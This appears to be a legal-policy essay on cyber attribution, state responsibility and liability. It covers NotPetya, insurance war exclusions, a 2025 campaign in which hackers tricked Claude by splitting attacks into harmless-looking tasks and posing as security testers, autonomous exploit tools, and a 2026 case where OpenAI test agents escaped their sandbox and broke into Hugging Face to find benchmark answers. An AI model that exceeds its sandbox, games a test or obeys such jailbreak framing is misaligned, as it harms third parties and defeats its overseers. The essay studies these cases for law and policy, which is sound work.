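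Chen and colleagues' European and Chinese teams disagree about how sure a state should be of who was responsible before it acts. The Europeans say that international law sets no standard of proof outside the courts, so a state may act on its own judgment but bears the consequences if it is wrong. The Chinese team thinks the evidence must reach some threshold first, though it concedes that nobody has clearly defined one. It also worries that states accuse each other in public without showing their evidence. No government that has published a position on disclosing such evidence accepts a legal duty to do so, and an accusation that leads to no further action may be lawful even when it is false.

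### Proposals to lower the bar

Tsagourias and Farrell propose looser tests of control. They argue that states often work with hackers through informal and deniable links, so a state can benefit from an attack while staying just short of effective control. Mačák also finds the present test "prohibitively strict".

One objection is that a looser test would make states answer for things they did not do. The International Court of Justice gave this reason in 2007 for keeping the effective control test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Another is that overall control would not cover many hackers anyway. The Tadić judges devised it for organised armed groups, and a loose collective of hackers who share a government's aims may have no commanders through whom a state could control it. Tsagourias and Farrell acknowledge this limit. Brazil objects more broadly that technical difficulty must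 not become an excuse "to lower the bar", in a national position reproduced by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

Tsagourias and Farrell also propose a preponderance of evidence as the standard of proof, so that a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than false. Courts usually demand more before they convict someone of a crime, and the International Court of Justice has demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against states. A preponderance standard would help victims of attackers who hide well, but accusations that only just met it would be wrong almost half the time. In the deterrence model, some defenders should not retaliate unless they are more than 75 per cent sure. The proposed standard would give them a legal right to act on weaker evidence.

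A better approach is a sliding scale, under which a state would need more proof for a severe response than for a mild one. Chen and colleagues describe this as the prevailing view. The European Union already has to meet a standard of proof, because people on its sanctions lists can challenge their listing in court, as EuRepoC's *Attribution* explains.

Some writers would shift the burden of proof, so that a state would have to prove its innocence if an attack was launched from its infrastructure. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in current law. The rule would also help anyone planning a false flag. The Olympic attackers worked through a server in France, so France would have had to prove its innocence.

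Another option is to let an independent international agency decide who was responsible, as Microsoft proposed in 2017. An agency would give small states without large intelligence services a way to make a credible accusation, and neutral governments might trust it more than they trust the accuser. But it would depend on evidence that others chose to share. In the Olympic case, the evidence identifying Russia came mostly from private records and secret sources. States are reluctant to hand over intelligence that might reveal how they got it, and an accused state could refuse to cooperate. Governments also like to choose whom to accuse and when. An agency, or any panel of experts with a good reputation, would probably do most good by checking evidence that a victim was already willing to show.

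### Merck's insurance claim

Insurers also had to consider who was behind NotPetya. Merck's property policies provided up to $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible, expressly including corrupted data and software. They excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers hired the consultancy Kroll, which concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia had very likely orchestrated NotPetya. Merck, which disputed the attribution, sued in early August 2018, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay later that month.

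A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021 without deciding who had launched the attack. He reasoned that the insurers had known for years that states carry out cyberattacks but had never changed their wording to exclude them, so Merck could expect the war exclusion to cover only traditional warfare. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) notes that courts read exclusions narrowly.

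The appeal judges agreed in May 2023. They wrote that applying the exclusion would have meant stretching "the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer limit" (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The exclusion required military action, and a cyberattack on a company with no military role did not count (Carrier Management, 2023). The result would have been the same whether a government or a private hacker was behind the attack (PropertyCasualty360, 2023, *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for Hostile/Warlike Action*).

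Many insurers had already settled. The remaining eight, with about $700 million at stake, appealed again, but the parties agreed to end the case in January 2024, as the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2024) records, so the court never ruled on the exclusion. The insurers had made the same mistake as a government that stops at naming the culprit. They had gathered evidence of who carried out the attack, but the exclusion they relied on did not cover it.

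Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had already told its insurers in August 2022 that specialist cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 must exclude war and any state-backed cyberattack that significantly impaired a state's security or ability to function. Policies had to specify whether they covered computers outside the affected state, which would matter a great deal to a company in Merck's position. They also had to set out how the insurer and the customer would decide whether a state was behind an attack.

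That last requirement proved awkward. In 2021 the trade body for Lloyd's insurers published model clauses that gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed another state. A politician's decision to accuse a rival state, or to stay silent for diplomatic reasons, could have decided whether a company got paid. Under such clauses, a customer hit by NotPetya might have waited more than seven months for an answer. In 2023 the trade body issued revised clauses in two versions, one with wording on attribution and one without. The version without it leaves the question to ordinary evidence and the courts.

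Insurers may be wrong to rely on attribution here. The biggest threat to them is an attack that hits thousands of customers at once, which costs them the same whether a criminal gang or an army launches it. They could instead exclude or cap losses from any attack above a certain scale. Nobody would then have to identify the attacker, but customers would lose some of the cover they now have against criminals.

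## The Claude Code espionage campaign, 2025: when AI does most of the hacking

In mid-September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software, to break into other organisations. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. These details come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which the company blames a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002.

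The law of state responsibility attributes an attack to a state when people with the required ties to that state carried it out or controlled it. Software did most of the work in this campaign, so attributing it requires examining what the people did.

### What the humans still decided

The hackers built a framework around Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A person entered a target, and the framework split the job into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude working in parallel. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers pretended to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was testing the targets' defences.

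In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, writing a program to exploit it, breaking in and exploring the internal network. A person spent 2 to 10 minutes reading Claude's findings and approving the break-in. In another intrusion, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying a database, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take. In each case, the human's share of the total time was at most one seventh.

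Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It infers this from the pattern and speed of the requests, which peaked at several a second, but it did not publish the calculation. The figure measures labour, and people still made the decisions that would matter most to anyone trying to prove intent or hold a state responsible. They chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attacking, authorised the use of stolen passwords on further systems and settled which data to take.

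Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic thought these errors were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but about a year later Google found a fully autonomous attack.

### Why Anthropic blamed China

It is hard to tell who was behind the operation. Anthropic describes it as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and has evidence suggesting that the hackers handed their access to other teams for longer-term work. Given this and the choice of targets, it is sensible to guess that they worked for an intelligence service, directly or as contractors. But none of this evidence points to China in particular.

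Anthropic did not name an agency, a unit or a person, or explain how it linked the accounts to China. It also did not publish any of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that security firms often release so that others can check a finding and search their own networks for the same intruders. China denied involvement.

Outsiders could repeat Kaspersky's test on Olympic Destroyer, but nobody outside Anthropic can do anything similar here. Outsiders would not have learned much from the hackers' tools anyway, because most were standard open-source programs.

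I would trust some parts of Anthropic's account more than others.

Anthropic could see what happened on its own service, and it had little reason to invent a story in which its product hacked government agencies. Its account of who the customers were is less certain, and a company whose safeguards have failed looks better if a state beat them than if a few criminals did. Anthropic may well be right, and it may have had account records or official help that it could not disclose. But the public has to take the attribution to China on trust. The American indictment over Olympic Destroyer, by contrast, named six officers and set out allegations that a court could test.

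### How AI hides the hacker

Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits, and using an AI agent removes many of these. When a model writes the attack code, the code doesn't show the hacker's style. An agent also works through lunch and at weekends, so a group like the Chinese army hackers of 2014 would not give away its time zone by stopping at those times. GTG-1002's operators still had to approve each stage, so someone with the logs could work out their working day from the timing of the approvals, but a fully automated attack would not leave that clue.

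AI also gives many groups the same tools. The code GTG-1002 wrote mostly connected Claude to existing software. In 2026 Google saw attackers using CAIRN and PentAGI, open-source frameworks in which AI agents probe networks for weaknesses, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Anyone can download these frameworks, as with Mimikatz, so their use does little to identify the attacker.

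Skill used to be a clue to who was responsible, because few groups could run many difficult intrusions at once. Anthropic expects that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to. The number of capable groups affects how sure investigators can be. Suppose, as an invented example, that four groups have the skill for an attack and are equally suspect at first. Investigators then find evidence that is ten times as likely if group A did it as if any one of the others did. The chance that A is guilty is now 10 / (10 + 3), or about 77 per cent, which is just enough for a defender who needs to be more than 75 per cent sure before retaliating.

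If AI gives the same skill to 20 groups, the chance falls to 10 / (10 + 19), or about 34 per cent, on the same evidence, because there are more suspects. The real drop would probably be smaller, since many of the new groups would have no motive.

### What the company behind the model can see

A hacker who uses a hosted model sends every request to the company that runs it. That company therefore holds logs tied to an account, which can be better evidence than the traces in a victim's network. Each victim sees only its own intrusion, but Anthropic could see about 30 targets and connect them. The logs also include the operators' own messages. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be security testers, which is good evidence that they knew their real purpose was illegitimate. Investigators seldom get such direct evidence of intent. Claude also documented each stage of the attacks, including the passwords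 and data it had collected.

Google, which makes the Gemini models, also draws on its own records, which it combines with the work of Mandiant, its incident response unit, according to a Google report from earlier in 2026. In September 2026, according to SecurityBrief, Google said that a China-linked espionage group had tried to use Gemini to design an automated system for probing networks. A vendor can therefore sometimes spot attackers while they are still building their tools.

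But an account does not necessarily reveal who is using it. SecurityBrief also reports that attackers hid behind proxy servers, stolen login details and fraudulent accounts. A hacker can avoid the vendor by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on his own machines. A vendor may also refuse to help, especially if it is in the country that investigators suspect.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a case that combined several of these problems. Investigators found a system, which they named exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left exposed. It monitored popular web software for security fixes, compared the code before and after each fix to identify the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it automatically. It used both leading commercial models and locally hosted ones, so probably no vendor could see the whole operation.

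Google believes this was the first cyberattack in which AI carried out the entire intrusion without human involvement. Only two months earlier, it had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks of this kind (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). But someone still built the system and switched it on, so the automation does not remove culpability.

Google said the hackers spoke Russian but did not name a group or a state. Its evidence was Russian comments in the code, including one in a settings file telling the user to enter the access keys for the AI models "right here, not in the chat", according to Riley. The wording suggests that a chatbot may have written the file for a Russian-speaking user. Comments are easy to fake and Russian speakers live in many countries, so Google was right not to name a culprit. Google learned as much as it did largely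 because the operator failed to secure a server.

Google also found that automated attacks of this kind leave a noisy trail, which for now makes them easier to detect. This helps less with attribution than the vendor logs do, because defenders can learn from the noise that an attack is happening but not who started it. In Baliga and colleagues' model, better detection without better identification can even weaken deterrence.

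### The Binance theft

Attribution still seems to work well in some cases. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI said North Korea was responsible (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It linked the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation. North Korea rejected the accusation.

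AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. In June an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September the hackers interviewed a second engineer for a fake job, including a video meeting with the head of an invented company, and got the engineer to download malicious code. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they launched the theft from one of those systems.

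Binance's chief executive said the hackers also destroyed their tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). But they could not erase the public blockchain records of where the money went. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from KelpDAO in April 2026, so investigators had earlier thefts to compare with this one.

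But tracing stolen money may not identify the thief. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers. After that, people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. This matters little for freezing the funds, which requires only the addresses, and companies and investigators froze about $3 billion. It matters more for sanctions against North Korea. The fake interview and the wallets alone do not prove that North Korea was behind the theft, so outsiders again rely partly on what the FBI knows privately.

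The case is also weaker evidence about AI than it might seem. The hackers spent months deceiving employees, and the only AI tool Binance described was its own. Elliptic's co-founder thought the laundering was probably automated under human supervision, not run by an AI agent. The case is good evidence that investigators can identify a well-known group when it steals something it has to move in public, but spies don't have to launder the documents they copy.

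### Will AI attackers stay noisy?

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that AI helps defence more than offence. His earlier work on subversion suggests one reason. Hackers work inside systems that someone else controls, and they want speed, strong effects and control over what happens. Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma because improving one of the three usually weakens the others.

Both AI campaigns fit this pattern. Exploit_agent was fast but noisy. GTG-1002 attacked many targets at once, but its sustained activity led to its detection, and its operators could not rely on Claude's results. Defenders do not have to hide in their own networks, so they can use AI more freely. For example, Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the campaign.

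Other researchers forecast highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which would plan and run whole campaigns without supervision. Evidence from 2026 supports their forecast on speed. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. When two flaws in the print software PaperCut became public, researchers used language models to produce working attacks within a day. According to Riley, a campaign that began four days after the disclosure hit hundreds of organisations and probably also relied on language models.

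There is less evidence that attackers have gained control or stealth. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work. Maschmeyer's argument therefore looks stronger on stealth than on speed, and stealth matters more for attribution. This could change quickly, and if agents learn to evade detection, investigators will depend even more on AI vendors' logs, which attackers can avoid by running their own models.

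### Whose act is an agent's act?

The simplest way to apply rules about people to an AI agent is to treat the agent as a tool and look for whoever used it. The NotPetya malware spread by itself, and governments still blamed Russia for it.

A state is fairly clearly responsible when one of its organs runs the agent. If intelligence officers use an agent to break into a foreign ministry, the break-in is an act of their state under Article 4. This should remain true if the agent does more than they intended, because it would be strange for a state to escape responsibility more easily for its software than for officers who disobey orders.

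It is harder to hold a state responsible for attacks by contractors. Anthropic called GTG-1002 "state-sponsored", but a state that merely funds hackers is not responsible for their attacks under either of the control tests. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, alleging that it broke into some targets at the request of Chinese government agencies and into others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the data. The requested attacks would fall under the instructions test in Article 8, but the others probably would not, even though a victim might see no difference between them.

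An AI agent adds another link to this chain, so a victim may have to show both that the state controlled the contractor during the operation and that the contractor controlled the agent. In GTG-1002's case, the approvals at each stage are good evidence of control over the agent. If a state official gave those approvals, they would probably satisfy even the strict effective control test.

Exploit_agent ran without such approvals. It attacked through whatever flaw the latest security fix revealed, and its operator may not have known which websites it was attacking at any moment. A state that paid a contractor to run such a system could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had not controlled any particular operation. Treating the system as a tool makes the contractor answerable for the agent's actions, but does not link the contractor to the state.

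Agents can also exceed their orders. Suppose a state tells a contractor to copy a ministry's files, and the contractor's agent deletes the ministry's backups to cover its tracks. For human agents, the International Law Commission suggests asking whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Deleting the backups looks incidental, but disabling a hospital on the same network looks clearly beyond it. The line is harder to draw for AI agents because operators often give them a goal without specifying the steps. An order to get the files by any means available would authorise a wide range of actions. The best evidence of what the operator ordered may be the prompts, which the vendor or the contractor holds.

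Proposals from 2026 would instead hold a state responsible if its conduct caused the harm and it could have foreseen harm of that kind. In the example, the state would probably be responsible for the deleted backups if it had provided an agent capable of destroying data and set no limits on it. This would help the victim if nobody ordered or supervised the deletion, because the victim would not have to prove that anyone had.

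The test is hard to limit. Publishing a capable open-weight model foreseeably helps some hackers, but few people would say that every resulting attack is an act of the publisher's state. The test would have to require a closer connection, such as a contract or a choice of target, and proving that connection would raise some of the same problems as proof under Article 8.

Foreseeability would also bring something like negligence into attribution, which the law has so far kept separate from fault. The law already uses foreseeability elsewhere. The commission mentions it in discussing which losses a wrongdoer must repair, and a state's duty to stop attacks from its territory depends on what it knew or should have known. It may be better to build on that duty and require states to take reasonable care over the agents that they and their contractors use. A state that failed to do so would be responsible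 for its own carelessness, even if the agent's act was not legally its own. The victim would still have to identify the state, and in the exploit_agent case Google identified only a language.

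## The Hugging Face intrusion, 2026: an attack that no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran on models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, whereas whoever built exploit_agent meant it to break into other people's computers. OpenAI admitted within days that the agents were its own, so their origin is not in dispute. Lawyers still disagree about whether anyone committed a crime, and about who should pay if nobody did.

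### How the two companies found the source

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype meant only for internal research. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and searched for the test's answers, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and took credentials (passwords and access keys), a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories.

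Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes more than 17,000 recorded events and concludes that an autonomous agent system drove the attack from start to finish. The investigators did not know which model powered the agents, but thought it might be an open-weight model or a hosted model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules. They reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reportedly suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated.

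OpenAI did not yet suspect itself when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Investigators linked the activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. They found the connection on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

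The match began when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials in its own response to the attack. Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigators had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Each of these clues is weak by itself. Some of the Hugging Face credentials the agents used were already exposed on the internet, so two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same ones. The outside account belonged to a stranger whose login details were also exposed. A server's name shows where traffic came through but not who was in control. Together, though, the clues are hard to explain unless both companies were looking at the same agents. Neither company could have established this alone, because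 OpenAI did not know which credentials Hugging Face had lost and Hugging Face could not see what was running inside OpenAI.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days afterwards, when Hugging Face told it (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Hugging Face had made the intrusion public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

### If OpenAI had stayed silent

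Both of Hugging Face's guesses about the model implied that a person had decided to attack. A victim who assumes this will look for a motive, and the evidence was consistent with several. Stolen code and credentials suggest espionage or preparation for a bigger theft, and the skill suggests a state or a well-funded gang. The server name would probably have led investigators to OpenAI eventually, but the natural explanation would have been that hackers had hijacked the server, as the Olympic attackers worked through a server in France.

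Only OpenAI's records could rule that out. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic had logs of what its customers had asked Claude to do. In this case OpenAI was both the model vendor and the operator, so no other company had a record of the agents' instructions.

A wrong guess would matter more if the victim were a government. Stanciuc reports that a complaint California filed against OpenAI in November alleges that the company's agents also took data from Australian government websites. A government that finds an unknown intruder in its systems is more likely to suspect a rival state than a test that went wrong. In Baliga and colleagues' deterrence model, that mistake would be a false alarm, and false alarms weaken deterrence.

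Some victims did not notice that AI models had entered their systems, so they would not have looked for a culprit. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that Claude models had gained access to the live systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three had not detected it. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access. By California's account, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and the company has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

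HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) points out that the victim of a data breach has the same legal duty to notify people whether or not the attacker was human. The law is much less clear about the attacker.

### Did anyone mean to break in?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people only if they intentionally access a computer without permission. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

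Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could treat the company as the reckless user of a dangerous tool. One part of the Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". Running a model that is good at exploiting flaws, with its safeguards off and some route to the internet, might count as disregarding a known risk. They cite two cases. In 1991 an appeal court upheld a conviction in *United States v. Morris*, where a self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from its creator. In 2021 a court found that a plaintiff had adequately alleged intent against Porsche, whose remote software update had caused damage that the company did not intend.

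The difficulty is that the Act requires intentional access. Laurie Voss, a software developer who read widely in the legal commentary, points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) that this applies even to the parts of the Act aimed at carelessness. Those parts concern careless damage, so nobody can hack a computer by negligence. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send the update to the car. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the models to enter Hugging Face, so neither case shows how that access could count as intentional.

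Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that sued OpenAI in September, claims that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness usually means that a person suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

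OpenAI's technical report gives this argument some support. In May an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again.

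But the report also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how the agents were cooperating. Several people each seem to have known part of what was happening. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls this a "many hands" problem, in which a company does harm but no one person in it is clearly responsible. These facts may show that OpenAI was careless, which is easier to prove than that one person chose not to look.

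Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that he told AFP the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway. British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, so it is unclear whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly is an offence.

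### Could the agent be the one who intended it?

According to Voss, the legal news site Above the Law avoids the problem by attributing intent to the models themselves. This is tempting because the agents pursued access to Hugging Face persistently and for a purpose, and they also seem to have been careful. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent ran every destructive command to the cloud servers only as a simulation.

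The strongest objection to punishing an AI model is that it is not a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026) that software can perform a forbidden act, such as entering a protected computer, but under current law it has no mind that could be guilty. It is also unclear what punishment would achieve, since OpenAI shut down the prototype and locked away its weights (the numbers that make up the model) without a court order. Voss describes a paper by Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch that makes the best case for punishing AI, by analogy with punishing corporations, but concludes that smaller changes to the law would bring most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks.

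Others would use the agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. According to Voss's summary, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts have always inferred and assigned intent to decide who is responsible, rather than simply reporting what was in someone's head, so they could attribute an AI system's conduct to its makers or users. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the goals the system pursued as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care, then trace each back to the human choices that shaped it.

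This could work well in civil cases, where a court mostly needs to divide blame among developers, companies and users. It is riskier in criminal cases. If prosecutors could charge a company with intentional hacking because its model had acted purposefully, hacking would effectively become a strict liability crime for AI developers.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that a machine that learns may act in ways its maker could neither predict nor control, and that blaming the maker would then be unfair. He concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. Krook applies the argument to AI agents. The agent is not a legal person, the developer cannot predict what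 it will do, and the user may have asked for something legal.

Voss finds the result absurd. He thinks that if he told a bot to make as much money as possible and it robbed a bank, it could not be right to say that no crime had taken place.

In the Hugging Face case the gap is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, because the kind of harm was predictable even if the victim was not. OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May. According to Voss, the older model GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times in the paper's tests, but 90 of those successes did not count because the model exploited a different flaw from the assigned one. With OpenAI's normal filters on, the system blocked the model before its first action in 88.2 per cent of runs, and in the rest the model never got past looking around. OpenAI therefore knew that models taking this test tended to stray from the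 assigned flaw, and that its filters stopped them. People at OpenAI chose to run the July test without the filters, although they did not control what the agents did next.

Prosecutors sometimes close a gap of this kind by charging whoever was nearest. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber had disabled the car's factory emergency braking, but prosecutors declined to charge the company and instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame tends to fall on the closest human whether or not that person had real control. No one had the safety driver's role in the July 2026 intrusion. The nearest equivalent would be the on-call staff who let a test run continue in June, and it would be hard to call them more responsible than the people who designed the tests.

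### Paying for harm that nobody intended

Civil courts can make a company pay without finding that anyone meant harm, so most proposals rely on civil liability.

One approach would treat OpenAI like an employer, which is automatically liable for what its staff do as part of their jobs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, "at least for now". Voss repeats Weil's example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles people too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents look more like the rough bouncer, since they pursued a goal OpenAI had set, by means it had forbidden. But a model is neither a person nor an employee, and a court would have to stretch the rule a long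 way to cover one.

Negligence fits existing law better. A court would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and California alleges in its suit that the attack was foreseeable. The plaintiff might not need to explain what happened inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior compares the problem to an autonomous car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event alone.

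OpenAI's best defense is an analogy that Voss has seen several people make. Removing a car's brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime, and a test of a model's full hacking ability only works with the safeguards off. OpenAI also had rules against this conduct and an isolated environment, which failed. The analogy justifies turning off the safeguards, but an engineer who removes the brakes also makes sure that the track has walls. The harder question for OpenAI is whether the environment was secure enough for models that it knew were likely to stray, after the warnings in June and early July.

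Product liability would treat the models as defective goods. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, mentions that a judge or jury could apply the standard of care in product design. One objection is that OpenAI had not sold anybody the product that did most of the damage. The prototype was for internal use, and the GPT-5.6 agents were running in a test set-up that customers do not get.

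Weil prefers strict liability, under which OpenAI would pay however careful it had been. A court would need only to trace the agent to its developer and measure the harm. The law already applies strict liability to blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because they stay dangerous even when done carefully. Weil would add the development of the most advanced AI, and would require developers to carry insurance as soon as they start using a model internally. Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

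The strongest objection to strict liability is that it makes coming forward expensive, and the Hugging Face case was easy to solve because OpenAI came forward. In an invented example, a break-in makes a developer liable for $20 million, and better containment costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a break-in from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. If victims always find the developer, containment saves 0.08 × $20 million = $1.6 million on average, so it is worth buying. If they find the developer only one time in three, it saves about $0.53 million, and a company that cares only about money will not buy it.

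The same company will also keep quiet after a break-in, because admitting it costs $20 million for certain, while silence costs about $6.7 million on average. For disclosure to be cheaper, the law would need to add a penalty of more than $40 million for hiding an intrusion. The assumed one-in-three chance of being caught may be too high, since two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case did not notice the intrusion.

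A negligence rule gives developers less reason to hide an incident than strict liability does, because only careless developers would have to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic both came forward when it was unclear whether any law would make them pay, so their doing so is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a stricter rule. Strict liability therefore probably needs a duty to report, a heavy penalty for concealment, and inspectors who can look at developers' logs.

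### Lawsuits, and bills in Congress

Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the company would not take legal action "at this time", but that he wanted lawmakers to update the law for this kind of attack. He also said publicly that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Weil notes that the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit were absent, according to Voss, since OpenAI had identified itself, had described in writing its decision to weaken the safeguards and had plenty of money.

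Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone. In June, before the intrusion, the US president signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the risk for companies that test models with reduced safeguards, but Voss reads it as aimed at people who deliberately use agents to attack.

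LASST's suit, filed in San Francisco on 29 September, seems to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST is seeking a court order but no damages, and that it claims the right to sue because the attack forced it to divert staff and money. Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

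LASST relies partly on AB 316, a Californian law in force since January 2026, which prevents defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The law removes the simplest defence, but LASST must still prove its case. LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime statute, alleging that OpenAI's agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. If the court decides that only people can know things, AB 316 will not help LASST prove that allegation. LASST's second argument, that OpenAI's testing was an unfair business practice, may be easier to prove because it concerns decisions that people made.

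California's own suit, filed on 16 November, relies on decisions of that kind. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. It alleges that OpenAI knew about the missing safeguards, not about the break-in. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing, and it wants a court order, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. That may be true, given Anthropic's disclosure, but it is a weak defence if the whole industry was careless.

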